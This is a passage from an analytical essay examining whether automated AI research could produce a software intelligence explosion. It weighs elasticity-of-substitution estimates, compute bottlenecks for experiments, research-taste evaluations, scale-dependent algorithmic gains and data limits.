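Nobody has a series of measurements for the increases, so Epoch's researchers have good reason to leave them out of a statistical estimate. But leaving them out of a forecast means assuming they are zero, which is hard to believe after ChatGPT and the reasoning models. Epoch AI now considers some earlier analyses of a software intelligence explosion too conservative. The most useful new evidence would be a measurement of how much more research a better-trained model does than extra copies of a weaker one on the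 same chips. Davidson and Houlden's estimate for this comparison, a factor of two, currently comes from small experiments and from differences among people.

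## Whether experiments need more computing power

Forethought and Epoch's researchers both lower their estimates of *r* because a fixed stock of chips would limit how many experiments AI researchers could run, but neither group has measured how large the reduction should be. Researchers can't tell which ideas will improve a large neural network without testing them, and tests use chips. A million AI researchers could plan their tests better than a thousand people do, but only up to a point. Later improvements are harder to find and take more tests, so progress would eventually slow without new chips.

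AI companies already use most of their research chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go maybe five times faster with ten times the compute.

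All this shows that experiments are valuable, but the sceptical argument depends on the further claim that a very large amount of extra thought could not replace them.

### Research with two inputs

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Economists often use a production function in which σ stays the same however much of each input there is, known as a constant-elasticity or CES function. For AI research it reads:

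*F* = [α × *K*^ρ + (1 − α) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*F* is total research effort, *K* is computing power for experiments, and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight α sets how much computing power counts, and the exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. If *K* and *L* both equal 1 today, so does *F*.

When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and adding labour can raise research effort without limit on the same chips. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, *K*^α × *L*^(1−α). Extra labour then always helps, but by less and less. With equal weights, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the effort. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort cannot pass a ceiling set by the term for computing power.

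Tom Davidson works through such a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using equal weights and a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83). If labour grows a thousandfold, *L*^ρ is about 0.25, and effort is (0.5 + 0.125)^(−5), or about 10. With unlimited labour, the second term disappears and effort is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Davidson treats effort as the pace of progress, so on these assumptions unlimited superintelligent researchers would improve software only about 30 times as fast as people do now.

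The table gives research effort for other values of σ, with equal weights and no additional chips.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | 25,000 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
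| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight on computing power, though Davidson treats this weight as less important. At a ρ of −0.2, raising that weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8.

### When the acceleration would stop

Whitfill and Wu put the CES function into Jones's equation to find out when fully automated research would cause an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and *r* must exceed 1. If σ equals 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must exceed 2. (Here *r* describes what happens when labour and experiments grow together.) If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be below zero, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number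 of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

Progress could still accelerate for a while with σ below 1, but Erdil and Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that the acceleration would be brief. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used an estimate of 0.7 from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. With that value, they wrote, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also argued more broadly that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too, and that this work would be worth far more than research alone.

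Davidson was not sure how Erdil and Barnett arrived at "less than an order of magnitude", but the CES function suggests a way. With equal weights, 1% more labour at first adds 0.5% to research effort. If ρ is −0.4, it adds only about 0.28% once labour has grown tenfold. The *r* needed for progress to keep accelerating therefore rises from 2 to about 3.5. Hardly any estimates for software are that high, so Erdil and Barnett are probably right if σ in AI research is as low as in manufacturing.

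The same calculation is a problem for Forethought's median *r* of 1.2, which already allows for a fixed amount of computing power for experiments but assumes that σ is exactly 1. Davidson later said this value was probably a bit too high and guessed that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. With equal weights, *r* falls from 1.2 to 1 after AI labour grows about fivefold if ρ is −0.2, or about 29-fold if ρ is −0.1.

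Davidson concluded that a shortage of chips was unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, because research effort differs little between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. This comparison is about how fast research goes, not whether it keeps accelerating, and even the speeds differ threefold once labour has grown a thousandfold. Acceleration can end much sooner. A company's research might reach several times today's speed and then gradually slow down.

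### Dividing the returns by three

Ho and Whitfill assumed a σ of exactly 1, which is more favourable to an explosion, and still ended up below the threshold. They gave computing power a weight of about two-thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending. That leaves a third for labour, the only input that grows when the number of chips is fixed, so an explosion requires a third of *r* to exceed 1.

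The arithmetic in their appendix is correct. Counting both staff and computing power at OpenAI gave an *r* of 0.95 if efficiency triples each year, and a third of that is 0.32. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a third of *r* is 0.67. However, the claim that all their estimates end up below 1 is true only of the central values. Erdil and colleagues' interval for reinforcement learning reached 3.7, and a third of that is 1.2.

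For anyone who starts from the *r* of 1.3 based on staff alone, the reduction is nearer fourfold, from 1.3 to 0.32.

How firmly this rules out an explosion depends on the weight given to computing power and on how fast efficiency has been growing. If efficiency has been tripling each year, *r* passes the threshold only if that weight is below about 16%. If efficiency has been rising tenfold each year, any weight below about 53% is enough. With Davidson's equal weights and tenfold growth, *r* is 1.07, which is above the threshold.

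Even if spending shares are a good guide to the weight, computing power's share is uncertain. The two-thirds figure rests partly on the $1 billion that OpenAI classed as research compute in 2024, when it reportedly spent another $3 billion on training. If nine-tenths of the combined $4 billion went on experiments, computing power's share would be about 84% before counting employees' equity, and the returns would have to be divided by six instead of three.

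Guesses by people in the field also vary. The Gemini researcher's answer, five times faster with ten times the compute, implies an exponent of 0.7. In the LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, one commenter expected that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, which implies about 0.43. These exponents equal the weight multiplied by λ, so the weights are higher than the exponents if researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

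### Elasticities borrowed from factories

Davidson's reply to Erdil and Barnett first questions whether economists' estimates of ρ apply to AI research. These estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and would cap the pace of AI progress at somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who compared a company where everyone is as good as the median employee with one where everyone is as good as the best. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast in the second.

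Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher ρ. Davidson cites Charles Jones's explanation that a factory can't do much with a sudden increase in workers until it has more machines, but that over the years people invent methods that suit the new mix. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. In principle they could do a neural network's calculations in their heads and need no separate chips for experiments, though Davidson offers this only as a toy example.

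Davidson also estimates ρ by considering which ceilings are plausible. After talking to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, options with no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. His range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ comes from this judgement about the ceiling. But the height of the ceiling is the point in dispute, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low one.

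Readers of the LessWrong copy, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, offered Davidson better support from history. One pointed out that computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by only three or four. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become the bottleneck, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but that share has not shrunk. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple version of the function.

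Another commenter answered that the price of computing power had also fallen by many orders of magnitude relative to wages, so the ratio of compute to labour would have risen unless the two were perfect complements. Inferring the elasticity of substitution, σ, requires comparing the change in that ratio with the change in relative prices.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu made that comparison. They assumed that a company chooses whichever mix of staff and chips gives it the research it wants at the lowest cost. The CES function then implies:

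ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

When wages double relative to the price of compute, σ is 1 if the company doubles its compute per employee and above 1 if it more than doubles it. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes and remove the ceiling.

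The other version of the model replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning tests close in size to its largest training runs. This number is research compute divided by training compute, with a multiplier for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. In the regression, the change adds training compute as a variable. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

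The two versions give different results because they measure the price of different things. The price of a calculation fell dramatically relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards chips, as buyers do when a cheaper product can replace a more expensive one. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent increasing amounts on experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

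Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different subsets and methods.

| Data | σ with computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently (27) | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation (27) | 2.77 | 0.13 |

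The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this doesn't fit the first column. The σ there is 0.89, which is below 1, so labour and compute are complements, with a ceiling of about 325 at equal weights. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't exclude a value below 1 either.

The data are limited. Whitfill and Wu had financial statements with total staff costs for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and they pieced together the other wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Their headcounts include people who do no research. The most serious problem is that they had no data series for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company in every year.

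A wrong but constant fraction would not undermine the first version. The second version can't support a firm conclusion, because a constant fraction makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which largely explains the very close fit (an *R*² of 0.98). The equation then reduces to a regression of headcount on wages, chip prices and the size of training runs.

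They still argue for taking the second version seriously. If the first were correct, adding training compute should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says these limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model and names it as a possible bottleneck for later research.

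### Whether experiments must grow with the models

When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Davidson thinks this removes the basis for the sceptical argument, because the input that was supposed to stay fixed now grows. In the CES function, if *K* and *L* both doubled, research effort would double too, whatever the value of σ. This removes the ceiling, and the condition for an explosion is again that *r* exceeds 1.

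But the relevant *r* is lower than before. Better software was already reducing the computing power each experiment needed, so past research effort grew faster than a count of chips and staff suggests. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, with that extra growth included and two-thirds of the weight on experiments, give an *r* of 0.58 if efficiency tripled each year and 0.86 if it rose tenfold. Dividing by three gave 0.32 and 0.67. Both methods give values below 1 because, when σ is 1, they put *r* above 1 under exactly the same condition. Reducing the computing power needed for experiments is therefore a good answer to Erdil and Barnett's ceiling, but it doesn't answer Ho and Whitfill's correction.

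Software improvements do not remove the limit that a fixed supply of chips places on research if experiments have to keep pace with the best models. An improvement that halves the computing power an experiment needs also lets the company train a better final model on the same chips. If researchers then need to test their ideas on better models too, they can run only as many tests as before. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's economic model has this property.

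Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are so important. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of their company's chips. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed.

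A commenter on LessWrong disputed the second point, arguing that a company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still devote half its training compute to 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the final run. If companies kept up that proportion, near-frontier experiments never became scarce, and we can learn little from the steady pace of progress about what would happen if they became scarce. Davidson believed, though not confidently, that the largest runs had taken up a growing share of OpenAI's compute since 2015. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on this share and had to hold it constant.

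Davidson also conceded that the near-frontier version fits the past better than the simple one. The number of near-frontier experiments has probably changed little over a decade in which effective research labour grew perhaps tenfold. Even at a ρ of −0.4, that would make experiments scarcer relative to labour without making additional researchers useless, which seems about right. The near-frontier version would also explain why companies spend more on chips every year, since they must do so just to keep the number of experiments from falling.

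A thought experiment gave Davidson the most pause about this version. Suppose a company has all of OpenAI's chips, but its staff are aliens who think ten times more slowly than humans, and the best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps by a factor of ten. If going from the aliens to human researchers helps that much, it would be strange for the benefit to stop at exactly the human level. A defender of a low σ can reply that the aliens already have more chips than they can use, while human researchers keep asking for more. Davidson doubts this, because even slow aliens could use extra chips to search automatically through thousands of designs.

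A separate empirical question is whether small tests reliably predict what works in a large training run. The answer depends on how much past progress came from increasing scale.

### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who picks the right experiment on the first attempt needs fewer chips than one who takes ten attempts. This skill, which people in the field call research taste, includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI systems acquire much better taste than people have, they can do more useful experimentation with the same number of chips.

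There was almost no direct evidence on whether experiments need more computing power until *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this question. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight machine learning problems, such as selecting training data for a small language model, and gave each researcher, human or AI, 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers only described experiments and interpreted results. The same AI programmer carried out everyone's instructions, so differences in coding skill did not affect the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the AIs with the best human attempt on each.

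The taste score is a multiplier on computing power. A model scores 2 if it needs 20 chip-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. The best of the 20 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the human cost per attempt. GPT-4 scored 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. If the recent trend continued for a year and carried over to real AI research, the improvement would equal a 16-fold increase in chips for experiments.

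Several other results from the same study are less favourable to an explosion. The quality of the answer after the full 40 hours doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Models were reaching the experts' level much sooner but were not surpassing it by correspondingly more. In real research the scoring rule is often hidden, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a newly invented method, though none of the human ones did either. *TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of problem, which may be the hardest part of taste, and uses far smaller experiments than AI companies do.

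A model that could predict an experiment's result would not have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. Progress was slow and steady, and on the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by around October 2030.

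They also put their growth rate into two models of AI progress, but stressed that these were naive extrapolations. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that better taste alone would produce an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress became self-sustaining for most plausible values of one uncertain parameter if AI directed all the experiments. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress was never self-sustaining once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

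A commenter on Davidson's note objected that research taste may itself depend on a steady supply of experiments, because researchers acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out and it goes out of date as the field moves on. Davidson replied that AI copies can pool what they learn. If moving the field forward one step takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might see ten of them closely, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000.

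### The experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each discovers. They also propose testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu announced in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to estimate σ. In their September 2026 paper with Cunningham and others, they were still asking AI companies to run such a trial, which would give teams random amounts of labour and compute. The paper reports no completed trial and warns that one would be expensive.

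Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper substitutes. One is to use AI labour in place of human teams. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The managers' answers would help to determine the weights, but they could hardly determine σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1 and by 1.46 if it is 2. No manager could guess that precisely, and a trial with human teams would have to be very large to detect the difference. Multiplying the labour by a hundred multiplies research effort by 2, 10 and 30 respectively, and even a crude experiment could detect those differences. A company would have to run that experiment with AI agents, because it couldn't give a team a hundred times as many people.

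Jaffe and Sherburn ran something close to a small version of this. They kept the chip-hours for experiments fixed and varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 thought between them. The multiplier rose with the amount of thinking across four settings. At the highest, the model had to keep thinking until its current experiment finished or it had written at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently as at the ordinary maximum setting, for 53% more total cost. The 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. Jaffe and Sherburn did not use the results to estimate σ.

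A larger trial of this kind on small models could measure σ for small experiments, but finding out whether researchers need near-frontier experiments would take training runs of near-frontier size. Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations have the chips for such runs.

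## Whether past gains came from larger training runs and better data

A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep enlarging its final training runs either. Leading developers have increased the computing power used to train their models about 4.2-fold a year, and some of the gains researchers attributed to better software may have depended on that growth. If so, the same research would achieve less in a software-only explosion, where that growth would stop, and *r* would be lower than the historical data suggest. This objection would hold even if AI researchers never ran short of chips for testing ideas.

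### How one invention can look like many

Some methods save a larger share of computing power as training runs grow, and researchers call these scale-dependent.

Suppose an old method adds 10 points to a model's score for every tenfold increase in computing power, and a new method adds 15. If both score 30 with 1,000 units of computing power, the new method's lead grows by 5 points with each further tenfold increase.

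| Computing power used | Old method's score | New method's score | What the old method needs to match the new one | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 1,000 | none |
| 10,000 | 40 | 45 | 32,000 | 3.2× |
| 100,000 | 50 | 60 | 1 million | 10× |
| 1 million | 60 | 75 | 32 million | 32× |

The gain rises to 32-fold without any further invention. If training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, the gain roughly doubles each year. An analyst who compares each year's best model with the old method will therefore report that software efficiency doubles annually, while one who uses the new method as the baseline will report no progress. If the number of chips were fixed, the gain would not grow.

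### Retraining the old designs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and others at MIT, looks for this effect by training old and new designs under the same conditions. The researchers took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with its predecessor, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the innovations gave small gains. A newer way of marking each word's position in the text gave a 1.44× gain, and a newer formula for the network's artificial neurons gave 1.17×. The largest gains from single changes, about 1.87× each, came from moving a step that rescales numbers inside the network and from using a newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training.

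Multiplying together the efficiency effects of individual components overstates their combined effect. When the MIT researchers replaced four components at once, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.4-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.3-fold. They suspect that modern components work better together, so an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than alongside other old components.

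They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the type of network it replaced. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing power to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. However, a Transformer with older components stayed about equally far behind the modern one at every size tested.

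The study identifies one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale. An influential guideline from 2020 was to put most of any extra computing power into larger models and relatively little into more text. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The MIT researchers calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it by experiment, and found that it becomes large only in big training runs.

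Extending both trends to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for a leading model in 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributes 846× and the corrected balance nearly 10×. Together they account for 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. All the other innovations combined contribute a factor of about 2.5.

According to Epoch AI, the largest Transformer runs in the study used about 10^18 FLOP and the largest LSTM runs less than 10^17, so the result at 10^23 requires extending the LSTM's trend by at least six orders of magnitude. Between the two measured points, the gap between Transformers and LSTMs grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in computing power. If the true factor were 2.1, the gap after six more orders of magnitude would be less than a third of what a factor of 2.6 implies. The LSTM may also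 have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. The MIT researchers acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether a network's design affects the slope. A speech study found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, while a machine translation study compared several designs, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid, and found little difference.

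### Why the totals differ

The MIT results give very different totals depending on the size of the training run, and people have quoted several of them.

| Total gain | Size of training run | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000× | no particular size | the 2024 baseline for language models, about a decade up to 2023 |
| 21,400× | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | LSTM to modern Transformer, extrapolated to a leading model of 2025 |
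| 6,930× | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | the same, for a leading model of 2023 |
| 155× | 10^18 FLOP | the same, with training runs held at this size |
| 60× | 10^15 FLOP | the measured 6.3×, multiplied by published estimates for other improvements, including better data |

The first two totals end in different years, so their near match is a coincidence. The figure to compare with 22,000 is 6,930, which is smaller by a factor of about 3.2. The MIT researchers think better data or many small innovations could explain this gap.

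The figure of 155 comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The MIT paper mentions only a 20-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP, but this is less than the 26-fold gap it reports for smaller runs, so 155 fits its data better.

A gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 means that efficiency doubled about every seven months, compared with about every 13 months for a gain of 155×. With the same growth in research effort, *r* would be about half as high for the smaller gain.

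But this halving depends on the level at which one holds computing power fixed. A company that had 2 × 10^23 FLOP for each training run in 2017, and never got any more, would have got the full 21,400-fold gain from the same inventions. A fixed stock of chips removes only the gains that come from enlarging training runs after a method is found. The largest runs are already around 10^26 FLOP, far above the level at which Forethought calculated the slowdown.

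Scale may also matter more than the MIT paper suggests. The paper counts mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grew with the size of the training run. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

### Faster progress but lower odds

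In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which roughly doubles *r*. But Ho also argues that existing models of an explosion count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. On balance, Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, though still possible. The criticism does not fully apply to Forethought's 2025 estimate, because Forethought multiplied *r* by 9/16 to account for this problem.

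Ho did not calculate the combined effect, but the two corrections could roughly cancel out. If fixed training runs halve the number of doublings per year, progress of 10× a year would become about 3.2×, close to the old baseline. The *r* calculated from OpenAI's staff would then fall from 2.7 to about 1.35.

AI researchers might avoid the limit by finding many improvements that work at any scale, or methods with much steeper scaling slopes than today's. Ho suspects both are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. But models improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does, and progress from better data may depend less on larger training runs.

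### Comparing methods at the old scale

Davidson's view changed during 2026. In September, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) conceded that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, and that this could very plausibly block an explosion. In November, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argued that the effect is probably small, because its size depends on how a company measures its progress.

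His example uses made-up numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP. It trains its best 2026 model with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company estimates from the scaling trend of its 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3×. This figure is too high for predicting an explosion because the new methods benefited from a larger run.

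To correct for that, the company would look at how well the 2026 methods perform with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that performance, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

Even this modest correction could matter near the threshold. A gain of 3.3× is 1.74 doublings and one of 2.5× is 1.32, so *r* would be about a quarter lower, and a value of 1.3 would fall to 1. More frequent comparisons would reduce the error. If the new methods arrived evenly through the year and the company compared them every three months, each comparison would involve fewer new methods and less growth in training runs, so the annual gain would be about 7% too high instead of 33%. This effect is much larger in the MIT study because it compares today's models with a design from before 2017.

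Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and that rumours of tenfold annual gains come from these comparisons. But most of the published values of *r* rely on models released years apart, so his argument doesn't apply to them. It supports a high *r* only if the companies' own figures are high, and outsiders haven't seen those.

Davidson wants AI companies to publish the missing data. For each generation of methods, they would report how well the new methods perform at the previous generation's training compute, and how much compute the old methods would need to match that performance. The dates and sizes of the runs would show how much the runs grew between comparisons. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, also argues for making such data public.

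### Finding methods that work only at scale

Larger training runs may also help researchers find new methods, which Davidson's correction would not account for. Henry Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem and the benefit was easy to overlook. It became important once models grew. AI researchers with small experiment budgets could overlook similar methods.

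Forethought describes the possible improvements as a series of pools, each accessible once training runs reach a certain size. No new pools would open on fixed hardware, which lowers *r*, but later pools might be richer than earlier ones. If an explosion began when companies could afford runs of 10^32 FLOP, there might be many methods left to find that don't work at 10^27. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence could raise or lower the odds of an explosion.

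Davidson had argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to show which methods will do well at scale. This is reason to doubt that outsiders could keep up, but it also suggests that an AI company could keep finding scale-dependent methods for some time after its stock of chips stopped growing.

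### How much progress came from better data

Better training data counts as software, so attributing past gains to it doesn't reduce the amount of software progress. But much of the improvement came from text and expertise that people had already produced, and AI systems doing research may not be able to repeat it on their own.

Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data matters more than new algorithms, which Epoch AI finds plausible. Developers used to train models on raw web text. They now use heavily processed and often AI-written text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Millidge adds that new methods, especially reinforcement learning, have recently started to contribute more. But reinforcement learning also depended partly on data, because a model can learn by trial and error only if it already succeeds some of the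 time.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested the idea directly. The researchers trained models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while switching recipes over the same period made it 3.7 times as efficient.

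Changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so the two overlap considerably when measured in computing power. The combined rate is also much slower than the baseline of 3× a year. The researchers give several possible reasons, including that many improvements work only at larger scales.

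Their result may also overstate the role of data at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Forethought cites a study that found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as computing power grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Most of the datasets in the experiment were also selected from the same archive of web pages. Better selection from a fixed archive can bring only limited gains, and the experiment didn't test whether synthetic text can extend the archive.

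Data also makes research effort harder to measure. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the outside workers paid to produce this data. If their number has grown faster than the staff, total research effort has grown faster than headcount, and *r* is lower than an estimate based on headcount.

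### Whether AI researchers could make their own data

Some of this work looks easy to automate. In response to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that AI systems could try many of the same changes, train small models on the results and keep whatever works. Progress on data might then speed up along with the rest of AI research.

Davidson, writing for Forethought, distinguishes three possible data shortages: too little data, low-quality data, and no data on some skills. Davidson doesn't expect the amount of data to stop an intelligence explosion, because better software means getting the same ability from less data and computing power, and because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

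Davidson takes data quality more seriously. Companies have so far raised the quality of their data towards the level of the best human work, for example by filtering out bad text or paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Once data reaches that level, there are no better examples to copy, so AI would have to produce them. He thinks it could do so by reasoning for longer, or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

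AI needs far more examples than people do to learn a new skill, so it might be worse at working with methods it invents than with existing ones. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. A method that an AI system invented last week would have no such literature. Davidson calls the extra work needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

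Davidson expects both problems to slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. He argues that the handicap is about the same at every stage. If each step takes 50% longer, later steps can still be shorter than earlier ones. In Jones's equation, a constant handicap lowers the constant θ and does not affect *r*. But if good data becomes harder to produce the further AI gets beyond human ability, the difficulty parameter β also rises, and *r* falls. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying constant, and nobody has evidence on whether it does above the human level.

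In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems learn what they have a chance to practise, and that the data they would need for most jobs doesn't exist. For example, there are many books about politics, but predicting the words of a president's biography doesn't teach anyone to win an election. The ability to learn from fewer examples doesn't help if no examples exist. Reed thinks simulations don't solve the problem either, because an AI system can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand, and because some information appears only when real customers make choices.

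Most of this concerns what happens after AI research is automated, when AI would have to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. Davidson answers that learning methods transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks don't. The same method mastered chess and Go, and the Transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. A method that learns as efficiently as people do wouldn't need much data. A thousand people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. He acknowledges that companies might refuse to share the recordings.

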